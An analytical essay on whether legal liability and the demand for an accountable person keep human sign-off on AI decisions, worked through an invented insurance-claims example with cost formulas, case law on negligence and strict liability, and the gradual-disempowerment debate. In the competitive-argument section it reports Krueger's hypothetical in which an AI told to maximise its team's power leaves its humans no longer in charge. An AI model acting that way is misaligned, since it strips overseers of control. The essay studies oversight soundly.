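# Legal liability and the demand for an accountable human as reasons to keep human sign-off on AI decisions

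## Why liability might keep people in charge of AI decisions

Human sign-off is a named person's approval of an AI output before that output takes effect. For example, a radiologist signs a report that software drafted, or a loan officer approves a refusal that a model recommended. Sign-off adds salary costs and slows decisions, and several writers on the long-run effects of AI expect competition to make companies give it up. Legal liability, the obligation to answer in law for harm, usually by paying compensation, may give companies a reason to keep it. A company that removes the reviewer loses someone whom a court, an insurer, a licensing body or a customer could hold to account. It will keep the reviewer if that loss would cost more than employing the reviewer does.

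Suppose an insurance company receives a thousand home-insurance claims a day. For each claim, an AI system reads the policy, the photographs and the plumber's invoice, and within seconds drafts a decision to pay or refuse. A claims handler then checks the draft and approves it. If each check takes ten minutes, a thousand checks take about 167 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 people.

### The competitive argument

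A rival could save those 21 salaries. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the general case, in which people could lose influence over economies, states and culture without any AI system seizing power. They argue that institutions now serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought. AI that does the work better or more cheaply would end that need. Managers and officials at every level would then come under pressure to cut human involvement, and those who refused would lose ground to those who agreed.

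If a rival insurer dismisses its claims handlers, charges lower premiums and answers claims in a minute, customers will like the lower prices and the speed. The first insurer must then copy the rival or shrink, however sincerely its managers believe in human review.

When the paper appeared online, one reader objected that people in power would not be so careless. Directors and shareholders want to keep their positions, so they would at least ask their AI systems where a given arrangement was leading and reject any that cost them control. David Krueger, one of the paper's co-authors, answered that merely taking advice from AI is uncompetitive when a competitor lets AI decide. Once software can simulate a meeting in seconds, he argued, waiting hours or weeks for people to hold one is "organizational suicide". He then described a simple model in which two teams of humans and AI compete, and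 whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The humans in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in team B ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicted that team A would survive and that its humans would no longer be in power.

Another participant in the discussion illustrated the idea with invented prices. One company spends $5,000 a month on a human employee and another $5,000 on five automated workers, while its competitor spends the whole $10,000 on ten automated workers. The participant asked which company an investor would fund.

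The reader who had objected still doubted that only one team would survive. Team B's AI could pursue power just as hard as team A's and still defer to its humans about what the resources are finally for, so the condition might put B at very little disadvantage, or only a one-time disadvantage. On this view, it is fine to hand decisions to AI, and what matters is who gets to spend the profits. That may well be right about ownership, but it does little to protect the claims handler's role. Shareholders can own a fully automated insurer, and human sign-off adds ten minutes to every claim, so Krueger's model looks like the better fit for sign-off.

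Distrust of AI would not stop the process either. In *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, which he wrote about a year after the paper, Krueger compares AI to a subordinate whom nobody trusts but who is too skilled not to use. He accepts that markets favour trustworthy AI when trustworthiness requires no trade-offs, but he doesn't think that is the case.

Gwern made this argument before the paper did. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that people using AI that acts by itself would have an advantage over people using AI that only gives its output to a person, because the first kind would be both better at acting and more intelligent. By 2026 a version of the idea had become management advice. Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, argues in his book *No One Works Here* for deliberately taking people out of the loop wherever machines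 decide better and faster.

Two reservations apply even before considering liability. First, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled while the system still made expensive mistakes, the claims handler would still be useful for catching them. Second, Davidson (2025) argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that handing decisions to AI that reliably shares human aims could be a very good outcome. A handler who overrules correct drafts does not help policyholders. Keeping a human is therefore worthwhile only if the human improves the decisions or retains some power over the system that would matter if it went wrong.

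### What the firm gives up with the reviewer

Krueger's example of two competing teams has no courts, so nobody sues team A. Elsewhere in his list, he compares AI to a button that pays $1,000,000 at each push but also warms the earth by a fraction of a degree. People keep pushing it because others bear most of the effects of the warming. Liability is one of the law's main ways of making the person who pushes the button pay for the harm to others.

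In a world with courts, policyholders sue the rival insurer, which has no handlers, over its wrong refusals and win. The company that insures it against such suits raises its price, or declines to cover decisions that no person approved. A large employer that buys policies for its staff asks who is responsible for refusals and learns that nobody in particular is. Each of these problems reduces the saving of 21 salaries, and if together they cost more than that saving, competition favours the insurer that kept its handlers. For each decision, the comparison is between the cost of a review and the liability it saves.

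A commenter on Krueger's list suggests that a thing tends to survive when more competitive processes depend on it, because each process gives a reason to keep it and limits what could replace it. The commenter adds that this may be the main way biological evolution conserves structures. A claims handler who only reads invoices has no such protection, since AI can do that. But an AI system has no licence to lose and no savings for a court to seize, and it can't be sent to prison. If firms need someone who can face those penalties, they will need a person however good the software becomes.

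This protection weakens if the law behind it does. Kulveit and his co-authors expect firms to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of replacing people. An insurer that saves 21 salaries can spend some of the money lobbying for a less demanding rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, adds that regulations requiring human oversight would be expensive, hard to enforce and under extreme pressure from competing jurisdictions.

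Liability avoids part of that criticism, though it is still open to lobbying. It needs no inspector, because the person harmed has a reason to sue. An insurer that sells policies to German households also generally has to answer to German courts, wherever its servers are.

### Only a signature

The insurer can satisfy everyone who wants a named person more cheaply by keeping one handler, who spends twenty seconds on each claim. That handler can approve a thousand claims in less than six hours. Every decision still carries a human signature, and the insurer pays one salary for review instead of 21.

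Such an approval is a rubber stamp, a sign-off given with too little time, skill, information or authority to catch an error. If courts, insurers and customers accept rubber stamps, an insurer that uses them will beat one that reviews decisions properly, because rubber-stamping costs less. It will also beat an insurer that does no review, because it has someone to answer for the decision. Competition and the demand for accountability would then together push insurers to keep a person who signs off on decisions but does as little as possible to check them.

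Mowshowitz doubts that oversight would amount to more. He expects people to agree to act as sock puppets for AI systems, and he questions the value of a reviewer who cannot follow what is happening and knows that arguing with the machine or slowing it down would probably get them replaced. The handler with twenty seconds is in that position. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the handler's name is on it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, meaning someone who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

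This forecast about incentives could fail if nobody accepts a rubber-stamped approval. A court will treat the two insurers alike if it sees only the signature, but may not if it sees the log of twenty-second approvals.

### Three forms of human review

People use "human oversight" for several arrangements that differ a good deal in cost and in what the person can do.

The example so far has been a handler who approves each decision. Only this arrangement is sign-off in the strict sense, because nothing happens until the person agrees. Its cost rises with the number of claims, so competitive pressure is strongest here.

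An insurer can instead have its handler review only exceptions. The system pays or refuses most claims by itself and passes on those that meet some test, perhaps a refusal above $10,000 or a draft in which the system has low confidence. If one claim in twenty meets the test, the handler sees fifty a day and can give each the full ten minutes in a little over eight hours. The insurer still pays only one person, who now reviews claims carefully instead of rubber-stamping them. The weakness is that the handler won't see a claim the system gets wrong with high confidence unless another rule flags it.

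In the last arrangement, an employee supervises the whole system, and claims proceed without waiting for human approval. The employee watches refusal rates and complaints, reads a sample of finished files, and has the authority to change the settings or switch the system off. The cost barely rises when the number of claims doubles. The supervisor will usually notice an error only after it has reached some policyholders, but may be able to stop it from reaching the next thousand, which the handler with the stamp cannot do.

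A rule or contract that calls for "a human in the loop" may not specify the important part, which is what that person does. The three arrangements give the person quite different roles, and a customer who demands a named approver for each decision could push an insurer away from careful review of exceptions and towards rubber-stamping.

### Who answers for a wrong refusal

Suppose the system mistakes a burst pipe for a slow leak, which the policy excludes, and drafts a refusal. The handler approves it. The family cannot afford the repair, the walls stay wet, and mould ruins the floor below.

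The insurer owes the money for the pipe under its contract, however careful it was. Whether it also owes for the ruined floor is harder to say. Countries treat that further loss differently, and many American states have a separate rule against insurers who refuse claims in bad faith. But a few concepts recur, with variations, across the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

Negligence is fault-based liability, which arises only if the defendant took less care than the law requires. The family would have to show that the insurer or the handler owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. Courts judge this against the standard of care, which is the level of care they expect of a reasonable person or professional in the defendant's position. A court would compare the handler with a competent claims handler, and the insurer with a reasonable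 insurer that runs such a system. Spending only twenty seconds on a burst-pipe claim would probably count against them.

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careful. Many legal systems apply it to makers of defective products. Where it applies, proof that a person reviewed the file carefully is no defence.

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in their work. If the handler was negligent, the family can sue the insurer, and normally will, since the insurer has the money. An AI system is not an employee, and the law does not treat it as a person that can commit a wrong. If no handler had worked on the file, the family would need to show that the insurer itself was careless in how it chose, tested or ran the system, which may be harder to prove than one employee's hasty approval. This counts against the idea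 that liability protects human review, because a human signature can make it easier for the injured party to recover money from the company, and a company that notices this has a reason to avoid human sign-off.

There may also be another company to sue, the software firm whose model cannot tell a burst pipe from a slow leak. That firm is the AI system's developer (the EU's AI Act says "provider"), and the insurer, which uses the system in its own business, is the deployer. How the law divides the loss between them affects how much the handler is worth to the insurer, because an insurer that can pass the whole bill to the developer saves little by catching the developer's mistakes.

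There are two separate questions: whether pressure from courts, insurers, licensing bodies and customers keeps a human in place at a price that rivals cannot profitably undercut, and whether that human controls anything. The insurer whose handler spends twenty seconds on each claim has kept a person who controls almost nothing. An insurer that gives up sign-off on individual claims, but employs a supervisor with the authority to halt the system, may have kept a good deal of human control.

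## When a human signature is worth its cost

A short formula shows when a review saves the insurer more in liability than it costs. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose an AI system drafts a decision on every disputed claim an insurer receives. These claims need more work than the thousand routine ones that arrive each day. The system's error rate, q, is 1%, and each wrong decision causes a loss, L, of $20,000, so the average loss per decision is qL, or $200.

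The insurer does not pay for all of this loss. Some policyholders never find out that a refusal was wrong, others don't sue, and some sue and lose. Suppose an insurer with no reviewer ends up paying a share a = 80% of the loss. Its average liability is then a·q·L, or $160 per decision.

Now the insurer has a specialist spend an hour on each draft, at a cost of $60 (w). The specialist catches half of the errors (d = 0.5), and the rest cause an average loss of $100 per decision. The insurer can also tell a court that a competent person checked the file. Suppose this lowers the share of the loss it pays from 80% to 40% (b = 0.4). The insurer then pays $40 in liability and $60 for the review, or $100 instead of $160, so the review saves it $60 per decision.

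In general, review pays when

w < a·q·d·L + (a − b)·q·(1 − d)·L + m

The accuracy value, a·q·d·L, is the liability cost the firm avoids because the reviewer catches errors, which is $80 in this example. The shield value, (a − b)·q·(1 − d)·L, is how much human review lowers the firm's liability cost for the errors the reviewer misses, which is $40. The term m is any extra revenue the firm earns because customers want a human involved, which is zero here.

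Nothing guarantees that b is lower than a. If a handler's carelessness is easier to prove than the insurer's, the shield value is negative and the signature costs the insurer money.

### Why the rubber stamp earns more

Suppose the specialist spends two minutes on each claim instead of an hour. The review now costs $2 and catches 2% of the errors. The court looks only at the signature, so the insurer still pays 40% of the loss from missed errors. The accuracy value falls to $3.20, but the shield value rises to $78.40 because it covers more missed errors. After paying for the review, the insurer gains $79.60 per decision, compared with $60 from careful review.

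| Average per decision, at a 1% error rate | No review | Careful review | Rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the review | $0 | $60 | $2 |
| Loss the insurer pays for | $160 | $40 | $78.40 |
| Insurer's total cost | $160 | $100 | $80.40 |
| Loss that falls on others | $40 | $60 | $117.60 |
| Total cost to everyone | $200 | $160 | $198 |

The court lowers the insurer's liability when a human signs off, even if the signature is a rubber stamp, so the insurer has less reason to pay for careful review. With no reviewer, preventing an error saves the insurer $16,000. With a signature, it pays only 40% of the loss, so preventing the same error saves it $8,000. Replacing the rubber stamp with careful review would cost another $58 per decision but reduce liability by only $38.40.

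The rest of the loss falls mostly on policyholders who recover nothing, though a court might also make the software's developer pay. This part of the loss is nearly three times as large under the rubber stamp as with no reviewer. Careful review has the lowest total cost, but the insurer has no reason to choose it.

### What happens as the error rate falls

If the system improves until it gets only 0.1% of claims wrong, careful review still costs $60 per decision, but the liability it saves drops from $120 to $12, so the insurer loses $48 each time. A rubber stamp still gains the insurer $6.16 per decision.

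With the other numbers unchanged, careful review is better than a rubber stamp only while the error rate is above about 1.5%. Below that, the rubber stamp is the better choice and remains worth its cost until the system makes about one error in 4,000 decisions, after which the insurer does best with no reviewer. An insurer whose software steadily improved would therefore move from careful review to rubber-stamping and then to full automation, even if the law stayed the same.

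Firms may also use better systems for decisions with more at stake. If the error rate is 0.1% and the average loss per error rises to $100,000, careful review breaks even, but rubber-stamping still gains $38.80.

Cheaper checking would also help. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on the conditions a regulated firm needs before it uses AI, measured how much of a tool's output a person must review. With a plain tool, the reviewer had to check everything, because nothing indicated how confident the tool was and so which outputs could be skipped. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. A similar saving would cut the specialist's cost to about $29 per decision. At an error rate of 1%, careful review would then be more profitable than the rubber stamp, provided the specialist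 still caught half the errors and the court still gave the same credit. At 0.1%, careful review would still lose money.

### What the court can see

The rubber stamp is the insurer's best option because the court gives two minutes of review the same credit as an hour. If the court treated the two-minute approval as no review, the insurer would pay 80% of the loss from missed errors and would gain only $1.20 per decision from the rubber stamp. Careful review becomes the better choice once the insurer's share after a rubber-stamped error exceeds 50%. That would happen if slightly more than a quarter of these cases exposed the two-minute approvals and led to the full 80%. Customers could also make careful review the better choice by paying at least $19.60 more per decision for a review they knew to be careful.

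It is hard to know whether the person signing off has real control over the decision. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, discusses the EU AI Act's rule that people must be able to override high-risk systems. He points out that outsiders can observe procedure, such as whether the firm assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person can override the system in practice. He calls procedure a poor proxy. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, so he has some interest in the problem being hard, but the point seems right. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly warns that a recorded review may be little evidence that an organisation could have detected or stopped the harm. It suggests looking at how good the reviewers' overrides are, how often they escalate cases, and whether they could change outcomes.

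Firms can create better evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give a reason when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree, and that firms audit a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. Both measures would cost the insurer money and leave records that a policyholder's lawyer could use, so an insurer that relies on rubber-stamping has good reason to avoid them.

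The insurer may not know how careful its own reviews are either. The formula treats d as something the insurer buys, but the specialist decides how hard to look. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into checking AI output. Checking is a burden on the worker, who also has to redo the task after finding an error. If the specialist's pay depends on the number of claims closed, finding errors is bad for the specialist, and the insurer could pay for careful review and get almost no checking.

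### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

So far we have assumed that a careful review costs a fixed $60. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026), Christian Catalini of MIT, Xiang Hui of Washington University and Jane Wu of UCLA ask what happens to that price as AI spreads. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks.

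Their model gives every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify is what a firm pays for a person to establish whether the output is right. It equals the expert's wage multiplied by the time before the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns almost at once whether code compiles, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. The wait counts as a cost because someone remains answerable for an undetected error meanwhile.

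A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the human wage. It can afford to verify the output when verification costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for checking. These two tests sort all work into four zones:

- **Safe industrial zone:** AI does the work cheaply and people can afford to check it. A burst-pipe claim with clear photographs would probably belong here.
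- **Runaway risk zone:** AI does the work cheaply but checking costs too much. Advice on a pension might belong here, since a mistake can stay hidden for decades.
- **Artisan zone:** automation is still too expensive, but people can affordably check the result.
- **Pure tacit zone:** both automation and checking are too expensive.

As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become worth automating, whether or not anyone can afford to check them. If reviewers also become less experienced, checking gets more expensive and tasks move from the safe industrial zone into the runaway risk zone.

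The verification budget is closely related to the right-hand side of the insurer's formula, which came to $120 for careful review at a 1% error rate. Catalini and his co-authors also find that firms spend more on verification when they face more liability, and less when their AI is better aligned with what people want. If firms face almost no liability, the budget collapses. But their model has nothing like shield value, because a firm can reduce its liability only by verifying more of its output. A signature given after almost no checking is therefore worth almost nothing, and liability looks like a more dependable protection for real review in their model than it is in the insurer's case.

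### Selling the guarantee

Their section on "liability-as-a-service" starts from a free-rider problem. A firm that works out how to verify AI output pays the whole cost, but the resulting tools, precedents and safety knowledge help every other firm. It also bears only a fraction of the harm its unverified output does to society. The smaller that fraction, the less it spends on verification, and if it bears none of the harm, it spends nothing. Buyers can't tell careful sellers from reckless ones, so cheap unverified output drives out verified output.

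The authors propose making firms bear more of the harm, through strict liability, compulsory insurance or requirements to keep audit trails. They expect that AI companies would then compete on their ability to guarantee results and to pay when those results turn out wrong, since any company can buy computing power. AI companies would need capital to cover the losses, and good records of past failures so that their experts could check new work cheaply. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini tells Murray that the companies that will profit are those able to understand and underwrite these risks.

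On the insurer's numbers, such a guarantee would favour careful human review. Suppose a company sells finished claims decisions and promises to cover every loss from a wrong one. Leaving aside the cost of running the AI, each decision costs it $200 without review, $198 with a rubber stamp and $160 with careful review, so a company that reviews carefully can charge the least. The rubber stamp loses its advantage because protection from liability is of no use to a company that has promised to pay the whole loss.

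At an error rate of 0.1%, the same guarantee costs $20 without review, $21.60 with a rubber stamp and $70 with careful review. The cheapest seller now employs no reviewer and pays for its mistakes. Customers still get their money, but no person has looked at the decision. Under liability-as-a-service, sellers keep a human reviewer only while the reviewer prevents more loss than the review costs.

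A guarantee might also help customers recognise careful review. The rubber-stamping specialist misses 98% of errors and the careful one misses 50%, so a promise to pay a fixed sum for every missed error costs the rubber-stamping company almost twice as much. Bauer studies such promises and finds that the company must have enough money to keep them and a court must be willing to enforce them. Customers can't prove every failure, so the promised sum has to exceed the loss to compensate them fully on average. If they can prove half the failures, it has to be twice the loss.

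Courts may regard a payment that large as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, English courts can enforce a payment above the actual loss if it isn't out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer suggests that keeping a person able to step in when the AI fails could be such an interest, but he knows of no court that has accepted this. He expects American courts to award only ordinary compensation.

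### Why the authors expect human review to erode

Catalini, Hui and Wu call the arrangement in which people check AI output unstable, because using it tends to destroy the conditions it needs.

People learn to spot errors by doing the work themselves, and the routine work that trains beginners is the easiest to automate. The paper calls this the "missing junior loop". It cites a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. In the simplest version of the paper's model, experience is eventually proportional to the time people spend practising, so halving the practice halves the experience and doubles the cost of verification. The insurer's careful review would then cost $120, which is what it is worth at a 1% error rate. The rubber stamp would cost $4 and still gain $77.60.

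The experts who remain help automate their own jobs. Each time the specialist corrects a draft, the insurer gets an example it can use to train the system. This lowers the error rate, which makes the specialist's next review less valuable. This has been called the "codifier's curse". Experts as a group might do better by withholding their corrections, but any one expert who refuses can expect to lose the work to a competitor.

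Each firm has a reason to skip verification, since it keeps all the savings and bears only part of the harm. Careful review costs the insurer $60 and prevents $100 of loss. If policyholders usually failed to recover their losses and the insurer paid only 20% of them, the accuracy value of the review to the insurer would be $20, too little to justify the review on its own.

Firms could try to avoid the cost of human review by having AI check AI. Catalini and his co-authors say this creates false confidence, because similar systems tend to make the same mistakes. *The Checking Problem* gives this worry some support. When the tool checked its own work, responses took 2.3 times as long and people still had to review 44% of the output. Self-checking was also the only configuration in which errors exceeded the permitted level.

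The paper doesn't present the decline as inevitable. It recommends simulated practice for beginners, tools that make AI behaviour easier to inspect, and liability rules that make verification worth paying for. It also recommends that AI systems fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can verify what they are doing.

### How far to trust the model

The prediction assumes that computing power keeps growing until AI can cheaply do nearly everything, while human checking remains limited by time and practice. The core model takes wages and verification budgets as given, although both would probably change as experts became scarce. It also assumes that AI checkers' errors are strongly correlated with those of the systems they check, which may be less true of a checker built in a different way. Some outputs, such as mathematical proofs, also need very little human judgement to verify.

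They do not calibrate the model to data. They cite figures on employment and AI performance but don't estimate how quickly experience decays, how strongly AI errors are correlated or how much firms would spend on verification under a given liability rule. They only sketch liability-as-a-service and leave its full formal treatment to a later version. In June 2026, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) still described the study as a working paper.

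In *Import AI 447*, Clark enjoyed the paper's ideas but wondered whether it was "theory slop". Parts of it read to him like AI-generated text, especially the economic theory, which he thought was there more for show than to support the argument. He admitted he had no way of knowing. The mechanisms are plausible without the equations, and there is at least some evidence for the missing junior loop. But an insurer can't use the equations to work out whether careful review will stop paying for itself in two years or in twenty, because nobody has measured how fast the cost of checking is rising in its business.

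## How negligence and strict liability value human review

The shield value of a signature depends on b, the share of the loss that the insurer still pays when a person has reviewed the claim. So far we have assumed a value for b, but in court it depends on the liability rule. Proof of a careful review can reduce b to zero under negligence, but under strict liability b stays at 100% no matter who signs.

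### The barge with nobody aboard

The best-known test for negligence comes from a dispute over a missing attendant. On 4 January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her mooring lines, and soon afterwards all six barges drifted away. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her, and she sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

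In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York, Judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner was at fault for leaving the barge unattended. He went through a century of similar cases, found no general rule, and explained why there could not be one. The owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the harm that will result if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

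B < P × L

Hand accepted that a bargee has to go ashore sometimes, and he left open whether one must be aboard at night. But tugs were constantly moving barges in a hurry around a crowded wartime harbour, and somebody was likely to be careless with the lines. He held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

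The barge owner bore none of the loss from the collision. Judge Hand reasoned that the men from the tug would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the mooring lines, so his absence made no difference to that part of the damage. The same reasoning could help a firm that never gave its reviewers any authority, because a policyholder who complains that nobody reviewed the claim must show that a reviewer would have changed the result.

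Hand's test is easy to apply to the insurer because its costs and losses are invented. At an error rate of 1%, careful review costs $60 per decision and prevents $100 of loss, so an insurer with no reviewer is negligent. An insurer that relies on a rubber stamp is also negligent, because spending another $58 on review would prevent another $96 of loss. At an error rate of 0.1%, careful review still costs $60 but prevents only $10 of loss. The insurer can then dismiss the specialist without being negligent, and if no cheaper precaution was available, it owes nothing in negligence for the errors that follow.

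The burden of review is harder to measure in real cases. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, gives the example of a hospital that buys a tool because it detects tumours from patterns no human can see. A doctor can't verify such a finding by looking at the scan, so the burden of checking is effectively infinite, and a court might conclude that the hospital was not negligent for skipping the check. Htin also worries that courts without a clear idea of the burden will infer from the accident itself that somebody was careless.

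### Custom, and the record of a review

Judges seldom have figures for all three of Hand's variables, so they can look instead to custom, meaning what other firms in the same trade do. If nearly every insurer has a person review refusals, an insurer that doesn't will have trouble convincing a court that it took reasonable care.

Custom is only evidence, however. *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932) concerned two tugs that each lost a barge in a gale while towing coal from Virginia to New York. Radio weather reports would have sent them into shelter, as four other tows had gone, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand still held the tugs liable. He noted that receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable, and that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. In 1843, an American court had similarly held a schooner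 liable for breaking loose with nobody aboard, although leaving ships empty was the custom of that harbour.

These cases limit how far competition can lower the standard of care. If every insurer dismissed its claims handlers, each could cite the others' practice in its defense, but a court could still find the whole industry careless.

Because a court judges the insurer's conduct, the insurer needs evidence of it. A file might show that a qualified specialist compared the invoice with the photographs, spent 50 minutes on the claim and gave reasons for refusing it. A judge can compare that work with what a competent specialist would have done. An insurer with no reviewer has to rely on its records of the software instead.

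A poor record may be worth very little. In the tugboat case, the barge owner's contracts excused it if it had used reasonable means to make its barges seaworthy. Hand found that the owner's pump inspections had been "perfunctory" and that it had not proved due diligence. This part of the decision concerned a contract, but a policyholder's lawyer could make much the same argument about a two-minute approval.

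Htin would give documents more weight. He proposes treating compliance with any widely recognised technical standard as prima facie evidence of care, which suffices unless the other side rebuts it. Firms would then know in advance what courts expect. But if the standard can be met on paper, the proposal would also help firms whose reviewers rubber-stamp AI decisions. Htin tries to prevent this by treating a firm as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the job so that the person can do it.

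### The insurer under each rule

Under strict liability, the insurer pays for every error, just like a company that guarantees its decisions, so a and b are both 100% and the shield value is zero. At an error rate of 1%, the insurer gains $40 per decision from careful review and $2 from a rubber stamp.

Under negligence, as before, the rubber stamp earns more if the court looks only at the signature, and careful review earns more if the court examines the effort behind it. (In a perfect application of Hand's test, a would be 100% and b zero. The example uses 80% and 40% because some policyholders never sue and courts make mistakes.)

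| Insurer's gain per decision, compared with no review | Careful review, 1% errors | Rubber stamp, 1% errors | Careful review, 0.1% errors | Rubber stamp, 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, court sees only the signature | $60 | $79.60 | –$48 | $6.16 |
| Negligence, court examines the effort | $60 | $1.20 | –$48 | –$1.68 |
| Strict liability | $40 | $2 | –$50 | –$1.60 |

Careful review is worth more to the insurer under negligence than under strict liability, because it can shield the insurer from liability only under negligence. An insurer facing an attentive negligence court would keep the specialist until the error rate fell to 0.5%, while a strictly liable insurer would do so only until about 0.6%. The difference is small, and between those rates the specialist costs more than the losses they prevent. A strictly liable insurer pays the whole cost of its errors and reviews,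 so it reviews carefully exactly when this reduces the total cost to everyone.

At an error rate of 0.1%, either kind of review costs a strictly liable insurer more than it saves, so the insurer drops human review. Strict liability therefore gives insurers a reason to pay for real review when errors are common, but to automate fully when they are rare. At 0.1%, the specialist would be worth paying for only on decisions where a mistake costs more than $120,000. Among the courts in the table, only the one that checks for nothing beyond a signature gives the insurer a reason to keep a human reviewer on ordinary claims at this error rate, and that reviewer misses 98 of every 100 errors.

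### How much the firm automates

These figures are for a single decision, but the insurer also chooses how many decisions to hand to AI. Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist, studied that kind of choice in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), where he distinguished the care people take from their level of activity, or how much they do the thing that puts others at risk.

His main example is driving. A driver who takes due care is not liable under negligence, even though careful drivers still sometimes hit pedestrians. Such a driver has no financial reason to consider the risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to make another trip, and so drives too much. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident and so skips trips that are worth less than the risk they create. Taxi companies under strict liability raise fares to cover the cost of accidents, so people take fewer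 taxis.

In the insurer's case, careful review still leaves an average loss of $100 per decision. If a court regards that review as due care, the loss falls on policyholders, and the insurer can double the number of claims it decides by AI without paying for any of the additional errors. Under strict liability, each additional decision adds $100 to the insurer's expected liability.

Policyholders are customers, though, so if they knew how often each insurer wrongly refused claims, Shavell's model implies that they would consider this when choosing a policy, and insurers would be careful even without liability. If they know only the industry's average, an insurer that improves its reviews can't charge more for them, so liability is needed to make insurers careful. If they are wrong even about the average, they buy the wrong amount of insurance under negligence. Strict liability avoids this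 because the price includes the cost of the errors.

Victims can sometimes prevent harm too, as when a policyholder photographs the burst pipe and sends in the right invoice. Shavell considers strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which careless victims bear their own losses. But he proves that when strangers injure strangers, and both sides can change their level of activity, no liability rule based on their care and the harm is fully efficient. Each side would choose the right level only if it bore the entire loss, which is impossible for both at once.

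Courts rarely include the level of activity in their test of due care, Shavell suggests, because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive. He adds that firms will spend too little on anything else that courts leave out of the test, such as safety research. A negligence court can read the specialist's file, but it is unlikely to ask whether the insurer should have paid for research that would make the AI's mistakes easier to spot. Negligence may therefore lead firms to spend too much of their safety budget on human review, which courts can see.

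### Defendants who cannot pay

Neither negligence nor strict liability works well if the defendant has too little money to pay for the harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose at most $30,000, and so takes too little care.

A small contractor that decides claims for other companies might be able to pay no more than $10,000 towards any one error. Under strict liability, at an error rate of 1%, it would expect to pay $100 per decision without a reviewer. Careful review would cut that to $50 but cost $60, for a total of $110, so the contractor would go without it. If a negligence court excused it completely for taking care, it would pay only the $60 for review, so it would employ the reviewer. Shavell considers the problem less serious under negligence because taking care removes the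 liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely.

That ranking does not always hold. Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than spending, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, firms take more of it under strict liability. The underlying problem remains either way, because no firm can lose more than it has.

Governments could make such firms buy liability insurance. Shavell finds that this improves care if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, the firm may take even less care, since someone else now pays for its mistakes. He notes that it is easy to verify that a power company has installed a safety device, but hard to tell how well it trains its operators. Human review presents the same difficulty, because counting the specialists on a payroll is much easier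 than finding out how carefully they review decisions. Governments could also require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both requirements can exclude poorer firms whose work is worth having.

He also considers criminal penalties, because people with few assets may still fear prison. A government worried about underfunded AI companies therefore has a reason to want a named person responsible for each decision.

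### Moving the loss to someone else

Under strict liability, a company must pay regardless of how much care it took, so a human's signature doesn't protect it. The company still has reason to look for someone to blame, because several doctrines allow it to pass part of the loss to another party.

A human signature usually helps a company avoid liability only if the signer works outside the company. An insurer is vicariously liable for its own claims handler's negligence, so it gains nothing by blaming the handler. But the developer that sold the insurer the software can blame the handler, who works for a different firm.

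Under comparative fault, a court divides the loss according to each party's share of the responsibility. Most American states allow this even when a claim against a manufacturer rests on strict liability. Suppose the developer would otherwise pay for every error, but a court assigns 40% of the responsibility to an insurer whose handler approved the mistake without checking it. At an error rate of 1%, the developer's average cost falls from $200 to $117.60 per decision, and the insurer pays for the review. The developer therefore has a good reason to require in its contract that a person approve every output. It also has less reason to improve the software, because preventing an error now saves it $12,000 instead of $20,000.

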